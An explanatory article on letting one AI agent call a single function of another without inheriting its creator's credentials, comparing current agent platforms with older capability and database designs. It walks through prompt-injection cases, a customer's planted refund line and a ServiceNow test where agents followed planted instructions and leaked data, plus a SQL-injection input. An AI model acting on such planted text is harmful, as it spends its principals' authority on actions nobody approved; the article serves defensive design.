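# Narrow grants between AI agents: calling one function of another agent without gaining its creator's authority

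## What happens when one deployed agent calls another

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that text the model produces can trigger a database search, an email or a payment. Organisations now run many agents, built by different people for different jobs, and connect them so that one can send work to another. The agent that sends the request is the caller, and the agent that does the work is the callee. A callee often holds passwords, keys and account access that belong to the person who built it, so a call meant to return one answer may also let the caller use everything that person's credentials give access to. A narrow grant lets a named caller use one function of a named callee, under stated limits. A function is a named operation with defined inputs and outputs.

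### A deployment and its creator

A deployment is one configured, running agent. It consists of a model, written instructions for that model, a set of tools, the data those tools can reach, and the credentials they use to reach it. The model may be the least distinctive part, since two teams can rent the same model and build very different deployments, such as one that can read a staff handbook and one that can move money.

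The creator is the person or team that built the deployment and whose accounts it may use. Products also use the words maker, author, builder or owner. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator or deployer" for the organisation that selects the model and tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials. A creator can be smaller than an organisation, such as one employee with one account.

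At a hypothetical company, Dana works in finance and deploys a ledger agent to handle routine queries. She connects it to her own account, so it can read 40,000 invoices, issue refunds and send mail. Omar works in customer support and deploys a support agent that answers customers. Customers ask about their bills, but the support agent can't see the ledger. Omar only needs Dana's agent to report whether a given customer's invoice is paid, due or overdue.

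### How the request travels

Two open standards cover the connections in this arrangement. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. A server offers functions, and the agent's model can request that one of them run. In the version released on 28 July 2026, every request is self-contained, so a server can handle it without a stored session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another, even if different companies built them on different software, and gives the caller a standard way to hand over work and follow its progress. Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

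A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as vertical, running from an agent down to its tools and databases, and A2A as horizontal, running between peers. When an agent offers other agents what MCP's documents call a tool, A2A's documents call it a skill. Both are functions in the sense above. Omar's need is ordinary for such a protocol. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* lists, among A2A's intended uses, a customer service agent that passes a billing inquiry to a specialised billing agent.

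Suppose a customer writes to ask about a payment reminder. The support agent's model reads the message and drafts a request for the ledger agent. To send it, the support agent needs to know the ledger agent's address and how to identify itself. Under A2A, it finds both in an agent card, a file where the ledger agent's operator publishes the agent's skills, address and security requirements. The address is called the endpoint, and the deployment accepts every kind of request there. A question about an invoice and a demand for a refund would both go to the same endpoint, since an A2A request has no field that names the skill the caller wants.

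Software on the callee's side then passes the message to the ledger agent's model, along with Dana's instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model either answers or produces a structured call with a tool's name and the values to fill in. The program around the model runs the tool with the deployment's credentials and returns the result to the model, which may then request another tool. Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation as any request by which a model causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something. Under that definition, looking up one invoice raises the question of authorization just as issuing a refund does, though the consequences differ.

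The ledger agent returns its model's answer, and the support agent's model uses it to write to the customer. A quick request can end in a single reply. For longer work, the callee opens a task with its own identifier, and can report progress on the task or pause it when the callee needs more input or further authorization (Jones and Blount, 2026, *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*).

A2A treats the callee as opaque. Ghumare notes that the caller gets a card, a task identifier and the task's states, but not the callee's tools, memory or model. This hides Dana's set-up from the caller but doesn't limit what a request can set off. Omar's agent can't see the refund tool, but it can still send a sentence that leads the ledger agent's model to request a refund, and the refund goes out if no other software intervenes.

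### The right to call, and two kinds of authority

People often say that an agent "has access" to another agent, and the phrase covers three separate things.

The right to invoke is permission to send the callee a request. Omar's agent has it once the ledger agent's endpoint accepts its messages. This permission does not determine what the callee may do in response.

A called agent works with the authority its credentials give it. The ledger agent uses Dana's credentials, which give it access to all 40,000 invoices, the refund system and her mail.

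A call also involves the authority that the caller or its end user already has. The end user is the person the caller is working for, if there is one. In the example, this is the customer who asked about the reminder. The support agent can read and reply to that customer's messages. The customer may be entitled to see only their own invoices, and neither the agent nor the customer can issue a refund.

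Holding one of these rights does not imply holding another. The support agent can have the right to invoke the ledger agent without having any access of its own to the ledger. An auditor at the same company might be allowed to read every invoice in the ledger but not to send Dana's agent anything. The serious mistake is to treat the right to invoke as if it included the other rights, by assuming that because Dana agreed to the connection, she must have approved whatever her agent does over it.

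An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly similarly distinguishes which agent is calling, what that agent may access, and whether an action further down the chain legitimately derives from an instruction further up. In its example, a payer asks a bookkeeper agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs authority over the bank account. By the same reasoning, Omar's agent doesn't need access to the ledger. It needs an answer from an agent that has access, and that agent needs some basis for deciding which requests to serve.

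The end user's identity can be lost when one agent calls another. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer's description of running such a system, reports that when a question passes between agents without the asker's identity, the callee answers under a service identity, an account that stands for a piece of software. The ledger agent works under Dana's account, so it would treat an unidentified customer's question as if it came from a member of the finance department.

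Writers use "authority" in two senses. In the causal sense, which fits this problem, a party's authority is the set of operations it can bring about, directly or through others. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for an industry group on digital identity, uses the word for the legitimate right to act, and contrasts it with capability, the technical means to act. It warns that this distinction disappears where access controls are missing, since an automated system then acts to the limit of what it can do. The distinction itself is sound, and would help a company settle who is to blame for a bad payment. But the causal sense has to come first, because an unwanted refund leaves the company's bank account whether or not anyone had the right to order it. The causal sense also covers indirect effects. If Omar's agent can get the ledger agent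 to issue refunds, then issuing refunds is part of its authority, even though nobody gave it a refund tool.

### Tokens, scopes and the software that checks them

Callers commonly prove their permissions with an access token, a piece of data that shows what someone has allowed the caller to do. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes how this works in the latest draft of OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to resources that another party controls. It compares tokens with the older practice of sharing a password. A program that holds its owner's password has overly broad access, which the owner cannot limit to part of the data or to a period of time. To cut off one program, the owner has to change the password, which cuts off all the others too.

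With OAuth, a separate authorization server issues the program a short-lived token after the owner approves. The token has a scope, which limits the types of resource the program can reach or its level of access. A read-only scope, for instance, lets the program look at records but not change them. OAuth doesn't define any scopes. Whoever runs the authorization server or writes an extension to the standard must define them, and the server that holds the data must enforce them. How narrow a scope is therefore depends on how it is defined. In Dana's company, a scope called "read invoices" would give the program access to 40,000 invoices.

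A call between agents can also involve two tokens. Omar's agent presents one at the ledger agent's endpoint to show that it may call, and the ledger agent presents the other to the ledger to fetch the data. Narrowing the first token's scope doesn't change the second, which is inside Dana's deployment. If the endpoint admits the call and the ledger agent then uses its usual credentials, a caller with a very limited token can still trigger a very powerful operation.

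A token has no effect until a program checks it. An enforcement point is software outside the model that allows or blocks each call or tool use. The US standards agency, NIST, similarly defines a policy enforcement point as the component that enforces access decisions when someone requests a protected resource, and treats making those decisions as a separate job. Bucci and Lu also separate the two jobs, and observe that organisations often write a policy and assume the system will enforce it. They would have the software refuse any action it cannot confirm as authorized, even when only a network fault prevents confirmation.

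Dana could put one enforcement point at the endpoint, to check each request before the model reads it, and another between the model and its tools, to check each tool call before it runs. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding whether to allow each tool call when it is made, instead of trusting the agent broadly from the start. Their reason applies to the ledger agent because the person who asked, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. A valid credential therefore does not show that the right party authorized this action for this task. A check at the endpoint alone can't establish this either, because the model has not yet chosen a tool when the request arrives.

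The enforcement point has to sit outside the model because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. A model receives its creator's instructions, a caller's message and a document's contents all as text, and it can follow a sentence from the wrong one. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent reads as data and which an attacker can fill with instructions. They class prompt injection as a way around authorization, since the agent acts on the planted text using the authority of the person it represents.

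A customer could try this on Omar's agent by adding a line to a complaint asking the finance system to refund the last three invoices. The support agent's model might copy the line into its request, and the ledger agent's model might act on it, issuing refunds that Omar never requested and Dana never approved. Dana could instruct her agent not to issue refunds for outside callers, which would probably help, but the same model that reads the planted line would have to apply that instruction. An enforcement point that blocks the refund tool during calls from Omar's agent works regardless of how the model interprets the text.

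### What it would mean to inherit Dana's authority

Omar's support agent inherits Dana's authority if it can get the ledger agent to do anything Dana could do, such as refund one customer, provide a copy of another's invoice, or send a message from her address. It doesn't need to have her password or know which tools exist. Nor does it need to have ever caused a refund, because it has the authority if a suitable request would succeed.

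A caller that receives only the word "overdue" has not inherited Dana's authority in this sense. Dana could have looked up the status herself, and the lookup may even run on her account, but the caller gets only that result and cannot use the call to do anything else. Some arrangements fall in between. If Omar's agent can look up the status of every invoice, it still cannot move money or send mail, but it can compile a list of all the customers who pay late. A grant therefore has to limit which records the caller can look up as well as which function it can call, among other things.

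Dana could refuse the connection, and Omar's colleagues would keep writing to her for each status. Or she could open the endpoint to his agent and rely on her instructions to the model. She doesn't yet have a middle option that lets Omar's agent learn whether a customer's invoice is paid, due or overdue without gaining the use of her account.

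## Whose credentials a called agent works with

Before Dana can offer Omar anything narrower than the use of her account, she has to decide which account the ledger agent uses when his agent calls it. The ledger agent could use her account, the end user's, or its own, or the two agents could share a store of credentials. Current products offer all of these options, and the choice affects what a caller can reach, whose name appears in the logs, and which jobs stop working.

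### The creator's account

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code. Microsoft calls the people who build these agents makers. A maker who adds a tool to an agent, such as a database connection, can let the agent log in with the maker's own account, a setting Microsoft calls maker-provided credentials. The agent then uses that login no matter who is talking to it. Microsoft warns administrators that an end user might therefore retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. In a post on common mistakes in setting up agents, Microsoft's security team writes that every user of such an agent inherits the maker's permissions.

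That slightly overstates the problem, because a caller can only use the part of the account that the agent's tools connect to. If the ledger agent had only an invoice search, Omar's agent couldn't use it to issue a refund, even though Dana can issue refunds. But Dana has also connected the refund system and her mail, so the caller can reach nearly everything that matters.

People choose this setting for understandable reasons. Duffy (2026), a maker writing on Microsoft's support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests. He had read-only access, which he thought was enough for the tool, and he solved his problem by switching to maker-provided credentials. Microsoft recommends the creator's login for low-risk lookups, such as a weather forecast or the support phone number for a postal code. It recommends the user's login where only certain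 people may see the data, which is true of invoices.

The ledger's log would show Dana's name against every lookup, including those triggered by a customer's question. Her company could find the real origin elsewhere, since Copilot Studio automatically records when someone invokes an agent and when the agent uses a tool, and Microsoft passes those records to its administration and compliance products. But Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for about four weeks in 2025 the product failed to log certain changes to agents' sharing and authentication settings. Microsoft fixed this by October 2025, but in March 2026 the product was again sometimes failing to log two of the four affected kinds of event. A maker who opened an agent to more people might therefore have left no record of the change.

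Very little breaks when an agent runs under its creator's account. The agent can run overnight, and callers never see a login screen. The bigger problem is that it keeps working for too long. Microsoft's security team warns that people can still call a published agent that everyone has forgotten, and that an agent may keep reading data after its owner has left the company.

### Defaults and blocks in Copilot Studio

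Microsoft and outside researchers disagree about whether a new tool in Copilot Studio uses the maker's credentials by default. Microsoft's description of its automatic security scan lists end-user credentials as the default for connectors and flows, the two usual ways of linking an agent to other software. The scan warns makers who change this default. Microsoft's older guide, *Use Power Platform connectors (preview) in Copilot Studio*, gives the same default.

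The security company BeyondTrust spent months reverse engineering the product and found otherwise. Its *Inside Copilot Studio* reports that the software "often" preselects maker-provided credentials when someone sets up a tool. Obsidian Security, another security company, also says the maker's credentials are the default. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a BeyondTrust researcher, made the claim without the "often" in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*.

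The default probably varies with the kind of tool. Microsoft's security team writes in its post that tools use end-user credentials by default, but a paragraph earlier it explains that makers often use their own login because that is the default for "certain tools", which it doesn't list. A creator in Dana's position would have to check each tool's settings.

Microsoft lets makers choose either option unless an administrator intervenes. Administrators can now block maker-provided credentials for a whole environment, the unit in which a company groups its agents. Microsoft first previewed this block in September 2025. According to a notice reposted by itelio, an IT company, general release was scheduled for 25 August 2026, with the block off by default.

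As soon as the block is turned on, every tool of every agent in the environment requires the end user's login, and makers can no longer rely on any stored credential, including API keys (fixed codes that many services accept in place of a login). Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because each tool call needs a live person to sign in. Microsoft openly acknowledges that the block breaks this kind of automation, which is a reason companies build agents. Administrators also can't exempt one environment from a rule set for its group, so they may leave the block off for many agents to keep a single useful overnight job running.

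According to Microsoft (2026), a newer check prevents makers from sharing agents and flows that rely on unsafe identities, such as maker credentials. According to Microsoft's notice, as reposted by itelio, the check would apply while a maker designs, publishes and shares an agent, and a public preview would begin on 24 July 2026. Microsoft planned the general release for September 2026 but warned that its planned dates may change.

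The safe-sharing check would catch the worst version of Dana's arrangement early. But because it detects her login, it would also stop her from sharing the invoice lookup, just as it stopped her from sharing refunds. Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that she could keep the login and share one function.

### The end user's account

With end-user credentials, the agent asks the person using it to sign in to whatever service the tool needs, and the action runs under that person's identity. If the person lacks permission for something, the agent can't do it for them, a limit Microsoft describes as deliberate. The connected service then logs the action under the name of the person who asked. ChatGPT workspace agents, which businesses build and share among their staff, have the same option. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, each person who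 runs an agent with an end-user account signs in with their own account.

The arrangement depends on a person who is present, has an account, and is using software that can show a login prompt. Slack, the workplace messaging service, doesn't meet the last condition. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who invokes the agent. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft supports user login for tools in Teams, SharePoint and a company's own website, but not in mobile apps. Microsoft may eventually extend the arrangement to background work. Dynamics Communities' *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* mentions a plan for events to start an agent with an end user's credentials, though Microsoft's own list of features due between April and September 2026 doesn't include it.

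Omar's end users are customers, who have no accounts in the ledger, so a login prompt wouldn't help them. The support agent has no account either. If the ledger agent could use only the end user's credentials, every invoice question and refund attempt would fail. Omar could ask the company to give his support staff ledger accounts, and a staff member could then sign in for each question. But that would give the whole department direct access to the ledger just so customers could get a one-word answer about their bills, and Omar uses Dana's agent to avoid this.

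### An account of the agent's own

OpenAI's alternative to the end-user account is the agent-owned account, a shared connection that the agent uses for everyone, so nobody has to log in during a run. Despite the name, a builder can set up this connection with a personal account, and the agent then works with the builder's credentials, as Copilot Studio's agents do with their makers'. OpenAI advises builders to use a service account instead, which belongs to no person, and to limit its access to what the agent needs. Administrators decide which roles may publish agents with such connections. OpenAI warns them that if a builder has used personal credentials, anyone who can use the agent may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator".

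An agent in Slack can't ask each person to log in, so OpenAI requires all of the agent's app connections to be shared. A builder who has used end-user accounts must therefore switch to shared ones to put the agent in a Slack channel, where it can be set to answer every message. OpenAI suggests choosing a trusted channel that contains only company employees. BeyondTrust illustrates the risk with the example of an agent that answers questions about a firm's internal work tickets and is open to everyone on Slack, including guest subcontractors.

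A company can also trigger one of these OpenAI agents from another system. OpenAI gives a support tool as one example, which is very close to Omar's case. The calling system presents an access token that works only for operations on workspace agents, but an agent started with that token could still open the ledger as Dana.

A real service account is a considerable improvement. Suppose Dana asks whoever runs the ledger for an account that can only read invoices, and connects her agent to it. No caller can then use the agent to issue a refund, whatever its model reads or decides, because the ledger will refuse the request. She would also disconnect her mail from the agent. By default, OpenAI also makes an agent ask for approval before it writes to an app, and builders can constrain particular actions, but requiring approval for writes doesn't stop an agent from reading every invoice.

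A single account has to cover whichever of the agent's jobs needs the most access. Dana built the ledger agent for her own department's queries, some of which end in a refund. If it has one account for both the ledger and the refund system, either finance loses the ability to issue refunds or Omar's agent regains it. She could build a second deployment with the weaker account, which might be sensible for two departments. With twenty callers who each need something slightly different, she would be maintaining twenty agents.

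A shared account matters less when everyone who uses the agent already has much the same rights. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes an agent that the company's accounting team built to prepare month-end accounts and that anyone on the team can use. An accountant presumably learns little from it that she couldn't have looked up herself. The shared account matters more when customer support calls the agent, because its account can read records that nobody in support can.

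When an agent uses a service account, the logs show which agent acted but not who asked it to. OpenAI's compliance logs record the start and end of each run, the agent's requests to connected apps, and the login used for the connection. An investigator could probably use these to match an entry in the ledger to a run, and the run to whatever started it.

An agent can also have its own identity without having its own account in the ledger. Each new agent in Copilot Studio automatically gets an entry, separate from any human's, in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts. Petri's *AI Agents vs. Identity* notes that Entra logs the agent's activity under that entry. But the permissions attached to the entry cover only which connectors the agent may use and, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, don't grant access to particular mail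 or files. The login inside the connector is set separately and may still be the maker's.

### A store of credentials that caller and callee share

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents on its platform. In a session, an agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, usually ones the developer has listed. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, each saved agent declares its own tool servers, but all the agents in a session share its stored credentials, files and sandbox (the closed-off computing environment where they run code).

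In Anthropic's example, a lead agent delegates to a researcher. Only the researcher declares the server for GitHub, a site where programmers keep code. The session holds a GitHub credential, but the lead agent can't access GitHub because it has no tool that uses the credential. If Omar's and Dana's agents ran in a session like this, only the ledger agent would declare the ledger's server, so the support agent couldn't open the ledger directly.

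It could still ask the ledger agent for a refund. It might also find invoices it never asked for, if the ledger agent had saved them to a file while working, because the agents share files. Anthropic also lets an agent define a helper on the spot, called an inline agent, which gets the tools and servers of the session's main agent. A developer can't give an inline agent fewer servers than the main agent has. To be sure that only listed agents take part, the developer has to turn the feature off, since it is on by default in the newest configuration.

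The shared credentials are stored in a vault. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* defines a vault as the collection of credentials associated with one end user, so in the intended use a team of agents works with one person's accounts. The connected service receives that person's login whichever agent made the call, but Anthropic records each agent's events separately, so a developer can tell the agents apart. A session can have several vaults. If two of them hold a credential for the same server, the platform uses the first match, so the order in which the developer listed the vaults determines whose account the agents work with.

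Storing credentials this way means no one has to sign in during the run, so background work can continue. But if a credential expires and can't be renewed, every agent in the session loses it. More people also have to be trusted. Anthropic warns that vaults belong to a workspace, so anyone with an API key for that workspace can access them.

For credentials that programs read from the sandbox's settings, Anthropic puts a meaningless placeholder in the sandbox and swaps in the real value as a request leaves, so the agent never sees the password or key. The developer can limit which sites may receive it. This makes the secret hard to steal but does much less to limit who may use it, because an agent that sends a request containing the placeholder to a permitted site gets the same result as one that knows the secret. These credentials also aren't tied to a declared tool server, so an agent that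 can run commands in the shared sandbox can apparently use them even if its definition leaves the server out.

OpenAI has adopted a similar design for developers, and its Agents API also attaches stored credentials to a session. In both cases, the vault determines whose accounts the group of agents may use, and the developer decides how to divide that access within the group.

### The ServiceNow case

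A called agent can avoid the risks of the creator's account by using the end user's credentials whenever a person is available to provide them. This is meant to stop people from getting more out of an agent than they could get without it, but a ServiceNow case from November 2025 shows that it can fail.

ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that can find one another and divide up a task. Unless configured otherwise, they run with the rights of the user who started the interaction. Aaron Costello, then head of research on business software at the security company AppOmni, tested what happens when an agent reads text written by a different user. He used an account with few rights to leave instructions in a record. When an administrator later had an agent work on that record, the agent followed the instructions and brought in a more capable agent, and the low-privileged account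 gained access to information the system had withheld from it. In other tests, Costello got agents to change users' roles and send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The system's access checks passed in these tests because the administrator had the right to perform every operation. The checks compared each operation with the rights of the administrator, who had started the task but never wanted the operation. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses authority on behalf of someone who should not have been able to use it. End-user credentials had replaced the creator's excess rights with the administrator's.

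ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. This response has some merit. Costello told The Hacker News that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" and followed from default settings, which customers can change. The behaviour was also shown in a researcher's tests, not in an attack on a customer, and AppOmni sells a product that watches for it. But the defaults were permissive. ServiceNow put agents published to the same place on one team and made them discoverable to each other automatically, and AppOmni found that administrators often didn't know this.

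Hardly any of AppOmni's advice concerns credentials. Costello recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool, and that companies split their agents into teams by task, so that an agent that only reads tickets can't call one that changes records. Both measures restrict which operations a request can lead to, but leave the administrator's account unchanged.

The same thing could happen to Omar if his company did give support staff their own ledger accounts. The effect of a customer's planted line about refunds would then depend on the rights of whichever employee handled the complaint. A junior clerk's rights might not be enough to issue a refund, but if the employee were a supervisor who can approve refunds, the money could go out, and the log would show the supervisor's name.

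### What the choice of account leaves for the grant

Dana's best option is probably the read-only service account. It keeps working when she is away, prevents any caller from reaching refunds or mail, and doesn't require customers or support staff to have ledger accounts. Her own account would also keep working when she is away, and the end user's account would usually protect refunds and mail, since few callers can issue refunds, but only the service account does all three.

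The account still gives Omar's agent far more access than it needs. It can open any invoice and read every line, while the support agent needs only one customer's status. The ledger can't distinguish a request from Omar's agent about one invoice from a finance colleague's request for a full list by login, because both use the same account. Only an enforcement point between the caller and the ledger has enough information to treat them differently.

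To do so, it needs a grant that names the caller and the function and also requires that the invoice belong to the customer who wrote in. That last condition is the hardest to check, because somebody has to establish who the customer is, and the support agent may have taken the customer's identity from the text of an email.

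## Earlier systems that separated the right to call from the rights of the called program

Dana wants to let Omar's agent use one thing her account can do, without giving it the account. People who shared large computers in the 1970s had a similar need. They wanted to run each other's programs, and a useful program often had to read or change files that its users weren't allowed to access. The designers of operating systems, databases and cloud services each found ways to let someone call a program without getting the program's rights. Any of these methods would give Omar most of what he needs, as long as the program he calls is ordinary code.

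### Protected procedures in Hydra

*Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) describes how Hydra, an operating system developed at Carnegie-Mellon University, controls access. Everything a program can use, such as a file or another program, is an object. A program can reach an object only by holding a capability for it, which consists of the object's name and a list of rights, such as the right to read or write the object. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can create or alter capabilities, so a program can't forge one or reach a file by guessing its name.

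A procedure's author stores capabilities for its private objects inside it. Someone who has only the right to call the procedure can start it but can't open those objects.

To make a call, a program identifies the procedure and lists the capabilities to pass as arguments. It can supply a mask with each argument to remove some of that capability's rights. The kernel then creates a new environment for the call and copies in the procedure's own capabilities. It checks each argument against a template that specifies the object type and rights the procedure requires. If an argument doesn't match, the kernel destroys the environment and the call fails. Otherwise the procedure runs with access to its own objects and the ones it received, but to nothing else of the caller's. The caller gets back only what the procedure returns.

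Cohen and Jefferson designed this to solve what they call the mutual suspicion problem. On most systems of the time, anyone who ran a colleague's program risked having it delete all their files. In Hydra, the program could damage only what the caller had passed to it. Its author could also let strangers run it without exposing its private data. On Hydra, Dana could have stored access to the ledger inside a procedure and given Omar the right to call it. He would have passed it a customer number, and the procedure couldn't have looked at his customers' mail.

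In one exception, which Cohen and Jefferson call amplification, a procedure that helps define a type of object can receive more rights to an argument than the caller had. For example, a procedure that adds data to a file may need to change the file's internal structure, which ordinary users can't do. Cohen and Jefferson argue that this isn't a real breach, because the extra rights apply only to objects the caller passed, and because people who distrust the makers of a file type probably shouldn't use it.

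Hydra's design also allows for bugs in trusted procedures. In one example, a user urgently needs to print a file that took her a long time to build, but hears that the printing procedure might erase it. Hydra lets her remove the right to modify the file before she passes it to the procedure. Amplification can't restore that right, so the procedure can't change the file even if the bug is real.

Changing environments took so long on Hydra's hardware that users made a routine a protected procedure only if its caller or author needed protection, or if it was so large that the delay didn't matter.

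Unix offered a simpler and much broader mechanism. The owner of a program can set a marker on its file, called the setuid bit, that makes the program run under the owner's account no matter who starts it. Actian's *Use Chmod to Set the Setuid Bit* explains that when a database administrator owns such a program, everyone who runs it has the administrator's access to the data until it finishes. Users can still do only what the program's code lets them do, but a mistake in that code could expose the whole database. Maker-provided credentials in Copilot Studio carry a similar risk.

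### Views and stored programs in System R

IBM researchers worked on the same problem for databases. In System R, their experimental database, only the person who creates a table can use it at first, but they can grant others privileges such as reading it or adding rows. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, explain how the creator can share less than a whole table by defining a view, a stored query that others can use as if it were a table. One of their example views shows the average salary in each department. Someone who can read only this view can't look up anyone's salary, although they could work one out if a department had a single employee.

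Griffiths and Wade have the database evaluate a view "in the authorization context of its definer". The reader has no rights to the salary table, so the stored query would fail if the database checked the reader's own rights. Griffiths and Wade also limit what the definer can share, so someone who can only read a table can't create a view that lets other people change it.

*System R* (Blasgen, Astrahan and colleagues, 1979) describes a similar arrangement for whole programs. A programmer submits a program that contains database commands, and the system checks whether the programmer has the right to perform each one. It translates the commands into machine code and stores the result in the database, which protects it from tampering. If all the checks succeed, the programmer receives a privilege called RUN for the stored code. When somebody runs the program, the system checks that they may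 run it but doesn't check the commands again. If the programmer later loses a privilege that the code needs, the system erases the code.

According to IBM's *GRANT (package privileges)*, current versions of the company's Db2 database call the RUN privilege EXECUTE, but still accept RUN as an old synonym. One user can grant this privilege to another user or to everyone.

System R handled some commands, such as queries typed at a terminal, differently because nobody could know them in advance. It compiled such a query when it arrived, and checked at that point whether the current user was allowed to run it.

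### One balance without the table

Many databases now let the person who writes a stored procedure choose whose rights it uses. Under definer's rights, the procedure runs with the privileges of the person who defined it, and under invoker's rights, it runs with those of the person who calls it. Teradata's *Rules for SQL Procedure Privileges* gives definer's rights as the default.

Suppose Dana's company keeps a table called balances, with one row for each customer. The database account that Omar's department uses, called support, has no privileges on this table. The administrator who owns the table writes a procedure called customer_balance, with definer's rights, which accepts a customer number and runs a single query:

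```sql
SELECT balance FROM balances WHERE customer = :number
```

The administrator then decides who may call it:

```sql
REVOKE EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE customer_balance FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE customer_balance TO support;
```

The first of these commands is easy to forget. EnterpriseDB's *EXECUTE Privilege* explains that its database lets every user run a new procedure until someone revokes that right.

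When support calls customer_balance with customer number 1187, the database checks that support may execute the procedure and that the administrator may read the balances table. Support has permission through the grant, and the administrator has it as the table's owner, so the procedure returns 214.50. If support tries to read the table directly, the database checks support's own rights to the table, finds none and refuses the request.

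With invoker's rights, the original call would fail too, because the database would check whether support could read the table. Invoker's rights suit procedures that should never do more than the calling user could, such as one that tidies up that user's own records. They resemble the end-user credentials in Copilot Studio, while definer's rights resemble the maker's. But an agent can use its maker's login for anything its tools allow, whereas the administrator's rights in this example apply to one line of SQL.

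The grant doesn't limit which customers support may ask about. Support could call the procedure with 1188, then 1189, and so on until it had copied every balance in the table. The administrator could prevent this by adding a condition to the procedure, perhaps that the customer must have an open support case. Support couldn't avoid the condition, since it has no other access to the table.

A careless author can also undo the protection by writing a procedure that pastes the caller's input into the text of its query instead of treating the input as a value. A caller could then send "1187 OR 1=1", and the query would match every row because 1=1 is always true. This attack, in which input that should be data becomes part of a command, is called SQL injection.

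How much harm this does depends on whose rights apply to commands built while the program runs, which Db2 treats differently from commands fixed in advance. For fixed commands, according to IBM's *DB2 Version 9.7 for Linux, UNIX, and Windows*, a user needs only the EXECUTE privilege on the package, the stored set of commands, and uses the privileges of whoever installed it. For commands supplied during the run, an older IBM manual says that by default the person running the program must also have the privileges for each command. The injected query would then fail because support can't read the table, but so would a legitimate request for one balance if the procedure built its query the same way.

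An installer can override this default and let everyone who runs the program use the installer's privileges for these commands too. The old Db2 manual *Application Development Guide* suggests that administrators who do this consider naming a different account, so that the program doesn't automatically get administrator privileges. There are now more choices, and IBM's *Determining authorization IDs for dynamic SQL statements in routines* lists four possible identities for such commands, including the procedure's definer and its invoker.

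Cloud services apply the same separation to functions that run on rented computers. In Amazon's Lambda, for example, one set of permissions determines who may invoke a function. A separate set, called the execution role, determines what the function's code may do, such as read from a database. A caller needs none of the role's permissions. Amazon also requires the person who sets up a function to have permission to assign the role, so that a junior programmer can't gain an administrator's rights by writing a function that uses them. Griffiths and Wade put limits on people who define views for much the same reason.

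### Hardy's compiler

In all of these designs, the called program has rights that its caller lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" of how this went wrong about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, its home directory.

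Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

It is hard to say which piece of code was wrong. Hardy considers having the compiler reject files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. The compiler could reject any file in SYSX, but the programmers wrote this code before the directory had that name, and some users might legitimately write there. Rejecting BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when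 the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this, the staff would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who started it and the licence. The compiler needed the licence to write the statistics, and should have used the user's authority to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler couldn't specify which authority it was using.

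Tymshare first let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use for each request. A request to open BILL with the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file had also become complicated. The last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

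Hardy came to prefer capabilities as the solution. Tymshare's system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to decide whether it was allowed to. A capability both identifies the file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL couldn't pass a capability for it, so the compiler wouldn't need to check any names.

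Programmers can do something similar on Unix today. In an example from University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a separate program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file. The compiler can't gain access to another file by guessing a different number.

Hardy had a commercial interest in this conclusion. By 1988 he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, was built on capabilities. His claim that such systems were usually smaller than their rivals comes from that work, but his explanation of the accident does not depend on it.

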